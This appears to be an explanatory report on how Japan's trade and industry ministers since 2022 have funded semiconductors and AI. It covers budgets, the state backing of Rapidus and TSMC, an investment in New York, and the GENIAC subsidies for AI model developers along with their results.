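# Japan's ministers of economy, trade and industry on AI and semiconductors since 2022

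## Who have the ministers been, and what can they decide?

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 経済産業省) runs the country's industrial policy and licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology. Four politicians from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) have led it since August 2022: Yasutoshi Nishimura, Ken Saito, Yoji Muto and Ryosei Akazawa. In that time, the ministry has paid for chip factories, subsidised computing power for AI developers, issued guidance to businesses that use AI and tightened its control over exports of chip-making equipment.

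Crediting a measure to the minister in office when it was announced is often wrong, because the programmes run for years and each of the first three ministers served less than a year and a half.

### Four terms

| Minister | In office | Prime minister | Why the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasutoshi Nishimura | 10 August 2022 to 14 December 2023 | Fumio Kishida | He resigned in a party funding scandal |
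| Ken Saito | 14 December 2023 to 1 October 2024 | Fumio Kishida | Kishida stepped down |
| Yoji Muto | 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Ishiba stepped down |
| Ryosei Akazawa | since 21 October 2025 | Sanae Takaichi | Still in office in November 2026 |

Nishimura became minister in a cabinet reshuffle, when Kishida moved his predecessor, Koichi Hagiuda, to a senior party post after ten months at METI. Some chip decisions credited to later ministers began under Hagiuda, including the first subsidy for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factory in Kumamoto. Nishimura had started his career as an official in METI's predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, and was minister for economic revitalisation from 2019 to 2021. He resigned with three other ministers from the LDP's largest faction, which had failed to report income from its fundraising parties.

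Saito was another former official of the old trade ministry and had already run the agriculture and justice ministries. In 2017 and 2018, Muto had been a state minister at METI, the rank just below minister.

Akazawa, by contrast, spent about twenty years as a transport official before he entered parliament in 2005, and later served as state minister of finance, according to METI's *Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry* (2025). He became well known in his last job before METI, as minister for economic revitalisation, when he negotiated with the Trump administration over the tariffs of 2025. 日本時事新聞's *赤澤亮正経産相はどんな人か* (2026), a profile drawn from parliamentary records, traces how the deal came about. The two governments announced an agreement on 22 July, and on 4 September Trump signed an order that cut the additional tariff on Japanese cars from 25% to 15%. In return, Akazawa and the US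 commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a memorandum under which Japan would invest 550 billion dollars in the United States, in semiconductors, medicines, energy and other fields important to economic security. A joint statement added that if the United States later put tariffs on chips, it would treat Japan no worse than the European Union.

Akazawa continued to work on the deal at METI, where part of the ministry's job is now to make the investment happen. METI (経済産業省, 2025) planned for the state to give 1.78 trillion yen in government bonds to the public insurer Nippon Export and Investment Insurance so that it could cover the risks. On 15 October 2026, Akazawa praised an American chip plant that the two countries had picked for the third round of investment, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026).

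Takaichi has kept him on twice, after the general election of February 2026 and in the reshuffle of 17 September. At a press conference that evening, she said she was keeping ministers in posts where personal ties with foreign counterparts matter, such as trade (Prime Minister's Office [首相官邸], *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見*, 2026). On 19 November, 日本時事新聞 still described him as the minister.

There was far less turnover below the ministers. Satoshi Nohara, the METI bureau chief who led the support for TSMC's Kumamoto factory and the founding of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, held his post for five years. 山田, 石阪 and 黒崎 (2026) call that term exceptional in *異例の任期5年を終えた経産省局長が振り返るラピダス*. It had ended by August 2026. All four ministers therefore worked with him on the same projects, which is a good reason to doubt that any new minister brought a new chip policy with him.

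### The minister's tools

A METI minister can support chips and AI mainly through spending, which follows the annual budget calendar. Japan's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named after the year it starts. In August METI sends the finance ministry its budget request for the following fiscal year. The cabinet settles a draft in December, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, then votes on it.

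The government can also add a supplementary budget partway through the year, and METI long relied on these for its largest technology projects. The one METI outlined in November 2025 included 1.16 trillion yen, plus commitments for later years, for crisis-management and growth investment. That category covered AI and chips along with energy, space, disaster prevention and much else.

Ordinary budget items must be spent within the year, which doesn't suit chip factories or long research programmes, so METI finances these through multi-year funds. The largest current one is named after research into "post-5G" communication systems. The state pays a subsidy into the fund, which is held at METI's research funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). NEDO then commissions work from companies, research institutes and universities. METI put 673.8 billion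 yen into the fund for fiscal 2026. The money goes to chip design and manufacturing technology and to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used by developers to build many applications. METI aims for at least half of the technologies to reach practical use. GENIAC, the programme that subsidises AI developers' computing power, also runs through NEDO.

The government holds its stake in Rapidus through another agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and no longer measures any part of the chip. METI's budget request for fiscal 2026 (経済産業省, *令和８年度歳出概算要求書*) lists investment through IPA separately from NEDO's running costs, inside a special account for advanced semiconductors and AI.

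Export licensing is probably the power that leaves a minister the most room to act alone. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, companies need METI's permission to export controlled products or pass on controlled technology. Cabinet orders set the broad categories, and METI ordinances set the technical thresholds. A minister can therefore tighten controls within an existing category by amending an ordinance after public comment, as Nishimura did for chip-making equipment in 2023. This requires neither a vote in the Diet nor money from the finance ministry.

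### Whose consent he needs

On everything else, the minister depends on other people, starting with the prime minister. Akazawa's New Year message for 2026 illustrates this. Takaichi had decided that the supplementary budget should be spent quickly and had issued what METI called "firm directives" to that effect. On 19 December, Akazawa therefore called in the heads of the bureaus concerned and told them to spend it at unprecedented speed.

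She also decides how much of AI policy he is responsible for. At the September press conference she gave Akazawa a new portfolio for AI transformation, which the government calls AX, to get AI into use in medicine, care work, transport, construction and small firms. She gave AI strategy to the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa. Minoru Kiuchi kept the growth strategy, Satsuki Katayama stayed at the finance ministry, and Kimi Onoda kept economic security. A METI minister who wants a national plan for AI chips has to deal with all of them.

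The finance ministry contests METI's budget requests. METI's request for fiscal 2026, filed in August 2025 when Muto was minister, left the amount for AI and semiconductors blank, to be settled later. Akazawa was minister by the time the government fixed the sum in December. It is hard to credit either man with the figure, which came out of negotiations across the government. The finance ministry also has its own investment money. According to its *Fiscal Investment and Loan Program for FY2026* (2025), a record 0.5 trillion yen of state risk capital was to go to fields that include AI and chips. That money comes from dividends on the state's shares in the telecoms company NTT and the tobacco company JT.

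How much the Diet constrains a minister depends on election results. Ishiba's coalition lost its lower-house majority weeks after Muto took office, and opposition parties forced changes to the fiscal 2025 budget. Since February 2026, Takaichi's two coalition parties have held 352 of the 465 lower-house seats, and that house has the final say on budgets. The Diet still takes up a lot of a minister's time. By mid-November 2026, 日本時事新聞 had counted 1,294 remarks by Akazawa as METI minister in the parliamentary record, more than in any other post he has held.

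METI shares responsibility for AI policy with other government bodies. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which serves the prime minister, coordinates the ministries' AI work under a law that parliament passed in May 2025. For fiscal 2026, it assigned disinformation and international talks on AI governance to the communications ministry, and digital skills and much of the development work to METI. The two ministries also wrote the AI Guidelines for Business together in 2024.

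AI funding is divided among the ministries much less evenly than AI duties are. METI does not write the national AI strategy, but it pays for most of what the strategy sets out to build. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts the whole government's AI budget for fiscal 2026 at 502.7 billion yen, up from 196.9 billion. A single METI item, the development of foundation models for robots and other "physical AI" (AI that controls machines), accounts for 387.3 billion of that, or 77%. The communications ministry's research into next-generation networks gets 11.5 billion.

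### From 10 trillion yen to 370 trillion

Three very large numbers recur in accounts of this policy, and they measure different things.

The earliest of them was a framework for AI and semiconductors, which Ishiba announced in November 2024, six weeks after Muto became minister. It was widely reported to involve 10 trillion yen or more of public support through fiscal 2030. Ishiba's cabinet adopted it on 22 November as part of an economic package. Although the commitment covers several years, the government still has to find the money in each budget. In the fiscal 2025 budget, METI attributed 143.3 billion yen to that cabinet decision and booked it in a separate part of the special account for energy.

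Chip subsidies are an unusual use of energy funds, but the state has paid for some of them with money it raises for decarbonisation. Of the 332.8 billion yen for AI and chips in the initial budget for fiscal 2025, METI drew 179.7 billion from that source. The government borrows this money through special bonds, which it expects to repay from carbon pricing.

The draft budget for fiscal 2026, which Takaichi's cabinet approved on 26 December 2025, raised the AI and chip allocation to 1.239 trillion yen, 3.7 times the previous year's initial figure. METI's total budget rose from 2.05 to 3.07 trillion yen, according to a table in its budget summary, and AI and chips accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the increase.

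Support for chips and AI did increase, but by less than the near-fourfold rise in the budget suggests. Ito and Nohara reported for Bloomberg, in *Japan to quadruple spending support for chips, AI in budget*, that METI planned to get most of the extra money from regular budgets from then on, where it had earlier relied on supplementary ones. Part of the rise is therefore money that would previously have come later in the year in a supplementary budget. Supplementary budgets still provided some of the funding. The finance ministry's budget examiner 内藤 (2025), in *令和８年度予算のポイント*, counted about 1.5 trillion yen for AI and chips by adding the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to the new allocation.

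The same caution applies even more to the request for fiscal 2027. METI planned to ask for 7.73 trillion yen, about two and a half times the year before, with 4.525 trillion of it under a new quota with no ceiling. But the request includes spending that METI would normally have left for a supplementary budget, because Takaichi wants to end the reliance on those, according to Adnkronos' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). The Greek journalist Καρδαμπίκης (2026), in *Ιαπωνία*, attributes about 1.434 trillion yen of the request to physical AI, chip production and other technology investments. The finance ministry had not yet reviewed the request.

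The largest figure is in Takaichi's growth strategy. In February 2026, a working group run jointly by METI and the Cabinet Office began preparing the AI and chip part. The background paper for its first meeting, 内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), proposed a roadmap for public and private investment. Yu (2026) reported in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* that by June the government had arrived at a total of 370 trillion yen for all strategic industries, including 101.6 trillion for AI and semiconductors. The government approved the strategy in July. Li (2026), in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*, describes the total as combined public and private investment through fiscal 2040.

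Spread evenly over the fifteen fiscal years from 2026 to 2040, the AI and chip share comes to 6.8 trillion yen a year. That is more than five times METI's allocation for fiscal 2026, when the whole national budget was 122 trillion yen. The figure is not a budget. Unless public spending grows enormously, companies will have to supply most of the money, and no minister can order them to invest.

Akazawa does not run the roadmap either, because Takaichi chairs the council in charge of it. On 6 November 2026 the council received a list of 28 priority products and technologies, including semiconductors and AI, that the government had picked from 62 candidates. The government intends to write an implementation plan by the end of the year and to concentrate investment in the next five years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026).

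## Which chip factories has the state paid for, and on what terms?

METI has committed about 2.6 trillion yen to Rapidus since 2022, more than three times the maximum subsidy it has offered for TSMC's second plant in Kumamoto. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and METI pays part of its construction costs in Japan. Rapidus has not yet sold a chip, so the state pays for its research and has become its largest shareholder.

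### What Rapidus is attempting

Rapidus wants to be a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Japan had half the world chip market in the 1980s and now has about a tenth, according to AFP's *Japan to pour additional $5.4 bn into chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Faisal points out in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026) that no company has built a business in the most advanced processors from scratch in decades.

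Rapidus licenses 2-nanometre technology from IBM so that it can skip the earlier generations of chips, which it never made. The technology uses transistors whose gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps all the way around the channel that carries the current. These transistors leak less current than older designs but are harder to make. The plant in Chitose, Hokkaido, is meant to handle both the front-end process of forming circuits on silicon wafers and the back-end process of cutting up the wafers and assembling finished products. Rapidus's selling point is speed, which it seeks by processing wafers one at a time. It hopes to win smaller customers who want an alternative to Taiwan.

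Nishimura announced the state's support for Rapidus, but much of the groundwork was done under his predecessor, Hagiuda. Japan and the United States agreed on principles for chip cooperation in May 2022, and in July METI decided to create a research organisation for next-generation chips, according to METI's *Announcement Regarding Efforts Toward the Establishment of Design and Manufacturing Bases* (2022). Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, launched Rapidus in August, the month Nishimura took office. A selection committee then chose it for a research project that METI had opened to applicants.

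### Five rounds of research money

METI approves Rapidus's research plan and budget one fiscal year at a time, and the money goes through NEDO.

| Announced | Minister | Research support (billion yen) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | Nishimura | 70 | 70 |
| 25 April 2023 | Nishimura | 260 | 330 |
| 2 April 2024 | Saito | 590 | 920 |
| 31 March 2025 | Muto | 802.5 | 1,722.5 |
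| 11 April 2026 | Akazawa | 631.5 | 2,354 |

The total matches the one in Reuters' *Japan approves additional $4 billion for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives "up to 2,454 billion yen". The difference is exactly 100 billion yen, so Jiji probably also counted the state's first purchase of shares.

These sums appear to be upper limits, so Rapidus may have spent less. Saito described his as "up to" 590 billion yen, and Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Provide Additional Aid to Rapidus* (2025) used the same words for Muto's. Construct Hokkaido, a local trade publication, calls even the first 70 billion yen a maximum.

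Muto approved the largest award, but the amounts follow the project's schedule and are weak evidence of how enthusiastic each minister was. The 2023 money paid for foundation work at the site and the start of joint development with IBM and the Belgian research centre imec, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Saito's award covered equipment and, for the first time, back-end research, which got 53.5 billion yen. Muto's paid for the launch of a pilot production line. By Akazawa's turn, Rapidus was mainly refining prototypes, and the back-end share had grown to 117.4 billion yen.

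The ministers gave different reasons for the spending. Nishimura called Rapidus a symbol of chip partnership between Japan, the United States and Europe. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024), Saito blamed the loss of the chip industry for Japan's "lost 30 years" of economic stagnation. When announcing or defending an award, every minister except Akazawa also stressed that outside experts were checking Rapidus's progress.

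NEDO puts the total budget of the fund behind these contracts at 3.5887 trillion yen for fiscal 2020 to 2029. Rapidus's awards come to about two-thirds of that, and the fund must also pay for GENIAC.

Some help for Rapidus doesn't appear in the table. In December 2025, Akazawa announced that a national research institute would open a chip research centre in Chitose to take advantage of Rapidus's location. Rapidus, its suppliers and universities would share the centre's equipment, including next-generation lithography machines, from fiscal 2029.

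### Why the state bought shares

Research contracts can pay for developing a manufacturing process, but Rapidus also has to finance mass production, and it wants to borrow more than 2 trillion yen from private lenders. Banks are more willing to lend to a company with more shareholders' money in it, because shareholders take the first losses. METI gives this reason for its next round of investment, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). By December 2025 Japan's three largest banks had sent Rapidus non-binding letters saying they would consider loans.

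Akazawa announced both of the state's purchases of Rapidus shares so far, worth 100 billion yen in February 2026 and 150 billion in June. The money for the first was already in the initial fiscal 2025 budget, set when Muto was minister, and METI took applications from 3 September to 2 October 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production* (2026). On 21 November, a month into his term, Akazawa selected Rapidus for support under the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, which let METI invest through IPA.

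The state has limited its own power over the company, at least while things go well. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* describes three kinds of shares:

- Ordinary shares carry votes. The state keeps these at 11.5% of the total, just enough to make it the largest shareholder.
- A second class carries no votes unless the business deteriorates. After the February purchase, these shares could have raised the state's votes to 40%. Since June the limit has been 60%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026).
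- A "golden share" lets the state veto major decisions. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025) gives the appointment of directors as an example.

The aim is to leave daily management to the private sector, but the state would get majority control only once Rapidus was in trouble, when control would be worth least.

Private investors have become more willing to fund Rapidus. Its eight founding companies first invested a total of 7.3 billion yen. In February 2026, they and 24 other companies added 167.6 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). But if research money is included, the state has committed about fifteen yen for every yen from companies.

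METI wants to buy another 400 billion yen of Rapidus shares by the end of fiscal 2029, which would bring the state's investment to 650 billion. It disclosed the plan on 19 October 2026 to a panel that advises the finance minister. So far it has requested only the first 150 billion, in its fiscal 2027 budget request. It hopes to request another 150 billion for fiscal 2028 and 100 billion for fiscal 2029. MLex's *Japan's METI seeks $940m for Rapidus in FY27 budget request* (2026) names the Innovation Platform Agency, formerly called IPA, as the investor.

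The government has also considered providing a further 300 billion yen in aid for fiscal 2027 and giving Rapidus state-owned assets at its production site in return for shares.

Rapidus now expects to spend 7 trillion yen in total, according to Fudzilla's *Japan flings another mountain of cash at Rapidus* (2025), compared with an earlier estimate of about 5 trillion to get ready for mass production. The state has committed or plans to provide about 3.3 trillion. Even with 2 trillion in loans and the companies' 175 billion, Rapidus would be about 1.5 trillion yen short, and would have to get the rest from new investors, chip sales or the state.

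### Can it make the chips, and who will buy them?

Rapidus's chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, conceded one of the main objections in 2024, when he told AFP that Japan was "more than a decade behind others". Members of the Diet have also asked why the state should give so much to a company that has never produced anything. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Muto (Excerpt)* (2025), Muto replied that Rapidus's competitors had not yet mass-produced next-generation chips either. That was a fair answer in April 2025, but it no longer holds, because TSMC was making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in stable volumes by the summer of 2026, and Samsung produces them too.

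Rapidus started quickly, opening its pilot line in April 2025 and producing a prototype by July, although its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). According to an account carried by Design & Reuse, the company met its front-end goals for fiscal 2025, which included giving early customers a preliminary process design kit, the technical information designers need to fit a chip to a particular foundry's process. In April 2026, Koike said Rapidus was on track to meet its targets for quality and yield, the share of chips that work.

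Rapidus has since reportedly had trouble making SRAM, a fast memory made of tightly packed transistors, where processors keep the data they are using. A foundry that can't make SRAM reliably can't make advanced processors. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, wrote on 21 November that the company had working transistors but was struggling to build working memory cells from them. According to Faisal, reports that month said Rapidus had missed a summer milestone for SRAM and that yields were improving slowly. Rapidus called its research confidential and said it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

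On 3 December Rapidus postponed production of some of its chips to the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later. Others should still go into production by March 2028, a spokesperson told Reuters in a report carried by البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026). Faisal, summarising the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, attributes the split to the timing of two design kits, a standard one for cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centres. Rapidus had planned to offer both in fiscal 2026, but now expects to deliver the standard kit in early 2027 at the soonest and the other around 2028.

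Rapidus blames the delay on customers' rising requirements for AI chips. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the reported trouble with memory cells.

The delay is awkward for METI because it affects Rapidus's AI chips, and every minister since Nishimura has cited AI as a reason to fund the company. The AI chips are also the ones likely to bring large orders. Rapidus had planned to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to DigiTimes. With only standard chips to sell at first, it will probably struggle to fill that capacity. According to Nikkei, the change could also make it harder for Rapidus to reach positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and list its shares in fiscal 2031.

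It is still unclear who will place those orders. In April 2025, Koike said he was talking to Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. More than a year later, James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers but none that had committed to buying in volume. Fujitsu and IBM Japan may be the closest to committing. NEDO is giving them about 76 billion yen to develop AI chips, which they will probably ask Rapidus to make. The state is therefore subsidising both the foundry and some of its likely customers.

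On 25 November 2025, a reporter asked Akazawa whether Rapidus could achieve results that matched the money. He answered, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025), that generative AI would make demand for chips "skyrocket", that the leading producers were only then moving to 2 nanometres, and that Japan had to compete at such a moment. He said he had gone to Chitose to see a lithography machine that cost as much as 50 billion yen, but that the engineers had convinced him. He also promised to learn from Japan's earlier chip policies, which he said had had "various pros and cons".

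Most of this argues for Japan to have an advanced chip industry. It gives much less reason to expect that Rapidus will succeed, and Akazawa named no yield, order or deadline by which the public could judge the company. Four days earlier he had called Rapidus a project that "cannot afford to fail", and in October 2026 he said the state was ready to support it until it could stand on its own. Outside experts may still review Rapidus's progress, but it's hard to imagine Akazawa cutting off its funding after these statements.

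### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC's first Kumamoto plant opened in 2024 and cost 8.6 billion dollars, according to AFP. Its subsidy, like much of the early money for chip factories, dates from Hagiuda's time as minister. The fiscal 2021 budget gave METI 617 billion yen for advanced chip plants under a law to promote 5G networks. METI slides from November 2022 include a forecast that the Kumamoto plant would benefit the local economy by more than 4 trillion yen over ten years and create over 7,000 jobs.

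Rapidus was a small part of chip policy in 2022. METI's chip budget for that fiscal year was 1.3 trillion yen, of which more than 800 billion was for factories. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022), Nishimura named TSMC, the American memory maker Micron and Japan's Kioxia as companies whose investments would secure the chips that Japanese industry needed. The 70 billion yen for Rapidus was for the next generation of chips.

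When Akazawa took office, METI had already agreed to support TSMC's second plant with up to 732 billion yen. Construction began in October 2025, but within weeks there were reports that TSMC might switch to 4-nanometre chips, and residents noticed that much of the heavy machinery had left the site. On 12 December, Akazawa relayed TSMC's assurance that "as of now" it had not changed the timing, volume or type of chip, and was not considering suspending the work, according to METI's transcript.

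About eight weeks later TSMC did change the plan. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, met Takaichi and announced that the plant would make 3-nanometre chips.

METI had approved the subsidy for the old plan, so the new plan put the subsidy in question again. On 10 February 2026, a reporter asked Akazawa whether METI might pay more if the investment grew. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026) shows that he praised the new plan but didn't answer the question. He said METI would first ask TSMC how much it meant to invest and when production would start, and then examine the revised plan.

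The switch is still good for METI because, if Rapidus fails, Japan could have a plant only one generation behind, run by a company that knows how to make the chips.

### A factory in New York

In October 2026, Japan also agreed to help pay for a chip factory abroad. The American foundry GlobalFoundries plans to build two plants in New York state for up to $21 billion. According to Tuoi Tre News, Japanese government-affiliated lenders will provide investment, loans and loan guarantees for the first plant, which will cost about $10 billion, and work is due to start before the end of the year. In 2023, GlobalFoundries sued IBM, alleging that IBM had shared its trade secrets with partners that included Rapidus.

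The project counts towards the $550 billion pledge in the tariff deal. Akazawa has said openly that bargaining over projects is hard. In February 2026, before a trip to Washington to discuss the first project, he called the Trump administration "a very determined counterpart" that routinely made America-first proposals even to its allies.

When he presented the GlobalFoundries plant on 15 October, he said it would help the two countries secure an advantage in AI by adding capacity for the chips that data centres need, and would strengthen economic security in both. He also expected Japanese suppliers to benefit, including small and midsize ones. METI expects Tokyo Electron to sell chip-making equipment to the plant and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo to supply materials, while the Japanese chipmaker Renesas plans to buy some of what the plants produce.

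Those orders would be a real gain for Japan, but the reason for its public lenders to finance a plant in New York is the tariff deal.

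## How has METI helped Japanese companies build AI models?

METI has mostly helped by paying for computing power. From 2024 it gave modest subsidies to dozens of developers through its GENIAC program. In 2026 it began putting far more money into a single company, Noetra, which plans to build a Japanese foundation model for robots.

### Too few processors

Training a large foundation model takes thousands of specialised processors, and Japan had few of them in 2023. Its biggest shared AI computer, ABCI, belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a research institute under METI. About 3,000 users shared ABCI's capacity of 0.8 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). According to METI's *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024), the developers of the world's most advanced models seemed to have used more than ten times that capacity.

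METI also worried about trade. In 2023, Japan spent 5.4 trillion yen more on foreign digital services than it earned from exporting its own, and METI expected the gap to widen if the country had to import AI as well.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2023, which the government drew up while Nishimura was minister, included 156.6 billion yen for computing capacity in Japan. About 40 billion was for expanding ABCI to 4.25 exaflops, and the other 116.6 billion was for companies that would build data centres and rent the capacity to AI developers. By September 2024 METI had approved six of these projects for up to 114.6 billion yen, four-fifths of it for Sakura Internet and SoftBank. It expected Japan to reach its target of 60 exaflops by the end of fiscal 2027.

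New data centres take time to build, and developers wanted processors immediately, so the same budget set aside another 29 billion yen to help them rent some.

### How GENIAC works

GENIAC started in February 2024, two months after Saito took over, but he inherited its design. The first call for applications had opened on 10 November 2023 and closed three days before Nishimura left office.

NEDO selects applicants through open calls, the first two of which lasted about a month each. The winners rent processors from cloud companies, and the state pays part of the bill. It covered half the costs of large companies. It gave smaller ones a fixed sum in the first call and two-thirds of their costs in the next two.

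For the second cycle, METI required applicants to show that they had already discussed quantities, dates and prices with a cloud provider. They could also ask METI to book servers for them at Amazon Web Services. Each server had eight Nvidia H100 processors. A developer could have up to 100 servers for six months, and had to pay for them even if it did not use them. Developers could not spend the subsidy on computers at public research institutes or national universities.

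Google and Microsoft supplied the processors in the first cycle. Much of the money for Japanese AI has therefore gone to American cloud companies, which does not reduce the digital deficit. METI could hardly have avoided this in early 2024, because the domestic data centres it was subsidising were not ready.

| Cycle | Development period | Minister when work began | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | Saito | 10 |
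| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Muto | 20 |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Muto | 24 |
| 4 | Fiscal 2026 | Akazawa | 16 |

The periods come from METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), which announced the fourth cycle on 4 June. The number for the third cycle comes from NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*. The first cycle had a budget of 9.45 billion yen, less than 1 billion yen per developer. That total includes 1 billion yen for developers who joined in May 2024.

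The 70 projects went to far fewer than 70 organisations. The software company ABEJA and the Preferred Networks group, which also designs AI chips, won support in all four cycles. Their repeated selection could mean that they did good work, or that they still can't pay for computing power without help.

Developers present their results in public at the end of each cycle. METI also tries to find them customers. According to METI, one of its matching events drew 30 companies and about 160 people, including possible users and venture capital firms, who could talk to each developer at a booth. In 2025, METI added a contest for AI applications with 800 million yen in prizes.

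### From language models to robots

Many of the first ten developers built general language models. The National Institute of Informatics was training one with 172 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The startup Stockmark built one with 100 billion parameters for business use, designed to make up fewer facts. But at the final presentations, a Microsoft executive remarked that some developers had moved away from general models during those six months (METI, 2024). A METI official at the event said the next task was to fit models to specific needs.

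The second cycle included models for the anime and pharmaceutical industries, regional climate services and self-driving cars, according to METI's *計算資源の提供支援事業 第2期 採択事業者一覧*. The cloud gaming company Ubitus proposed a model with 405 billion parameters for tourism. In the third, one startup worked on generating control programs for factory machinery. By the fourth, listed in NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, almost every project had a narrow purpose, such as car repair, security video, robotaxis or predicting the next steps of an operation.

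METI has since renamed this part of GENIAC the "Domain-Specific Model Development Program" and added related schemes. In May 2026 it selected nine projects that prepare manufacturing and other data for use in AI, and two that develop models to control vehicles, drones or ships, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026). The robot projects can run for up to three years, much longer than the usual GENIAC cycle. By October, GENIAC's METI website listed 62 participants in its current programmes, 46 of them working on robots or data.

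The change makes sense for a country with strong manufacturers. METI argues that developers have already used much of the public web for training, so companies' private data will matter more. According to slides from the agriculture ministry (MAFF), such workplace data makes up 60% of all data in circulation worldwide. Japanese factories and hospitals have plenty of it, and a small developer with access to it has a better chance than one that tries to outspend OpenAI on a general chatbot.

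### How good are the models?

GENIAC's best-documented early success came from the University of Tokyo. The university divided about 200 graduates of its language-model course into seven teams, which competed to build a 10-billion-parameter model. The winners then built a larger "8x8B" model, which combines eight networks of about 8 billion parameters each. It scored 76 on JGLUE, a set of tests of Japanese language understanding, beating OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to NEDO. The university published the model with its code, its training data and an account of how it was made.

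GPT-3.5 Turbo was a low standard by August 2024, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Another participant, ELYZA, said its model surpassed GPT-4, but the company had built it on existing models such as Meta's Llama.

Rakuten AI 3.0, the most prominent result of the third cycle, raises the same issue. The online retailer Rakuten unveiled it in December 2025 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten was already using the model in its own services and said it cut their AI costs by up to 90% (Rakuten, 2025). It released the model to outside developers on 17 March 2026 (Rakuten, 2026).

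Within a day, developers noticed that the configuration file listed the architecture as DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, according to the technology site Kocpc. The number of layers and other settings also matched. Rakuten had said only that it built on work from the open-source community, according to the news site Coinlive. Eight months earlier, at the start of the cycle, Rakuten's representative had described plans for a "next-generation model" with a new kind of memory, according to METI (2025).

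Rakuten may well have followed GENIAC's rules, because METI allowed developers, at least in the second cycle, to further train existing models, including foreign ones. That is a sensible way to get a useful product cheaply, but a weak basis for calling the result Japan's own. Rakuten should have named the model it started from.

Coinlive says Rakuten AI 3.0 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old by then, on several Japanese tests. In both 2024 and 2026, GENIAC's developers compared their models with American ones that were well over a year old, and did so in Japanese, where their own models should be strongest. No Japanese model is close to the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google today.

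There is little independent evaluation of GENIAC itself. It gives awards at its presentations, but the participants vote for the winners. In December 2025 NEDO invited bids for a study of how Japan should develop foundation models and get the most out of GENIAC, so a fuller assessment may follow.

Commercial use is also hard to measure, though the state may become a large customer. The Digital Agency wants about 180,000 civil servants to have access to generative AI by the end of fiscal 2026 and plans to buy Japanese foundation models by fiscal 2027, according to 吳's *日本推動AI主權戰略 運算國產化、數據安全打造科技新局* (2026).

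### The case of Alt

GENIAC's clearest failure was selecting Alt, a Tokyo developer, for its second cycle. Alt had submitted a proposal for the world's best Japanese language processing. Only 19 participants presented their results on 9 June 2025, and METI's account (2025) lists them without mentioning Alt.

In October 2025 prosecutors arrested Alt's founder, Kazutaka Yonekura, and three others on suspicion of inflating the company's sales. According to Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Arrested for Window-Dressing* (2025), the false figures covered January 2022 to June 2024 and went to a financial regulator in September 2024. METI and NEDO were assessing applications for the second cycle that month.

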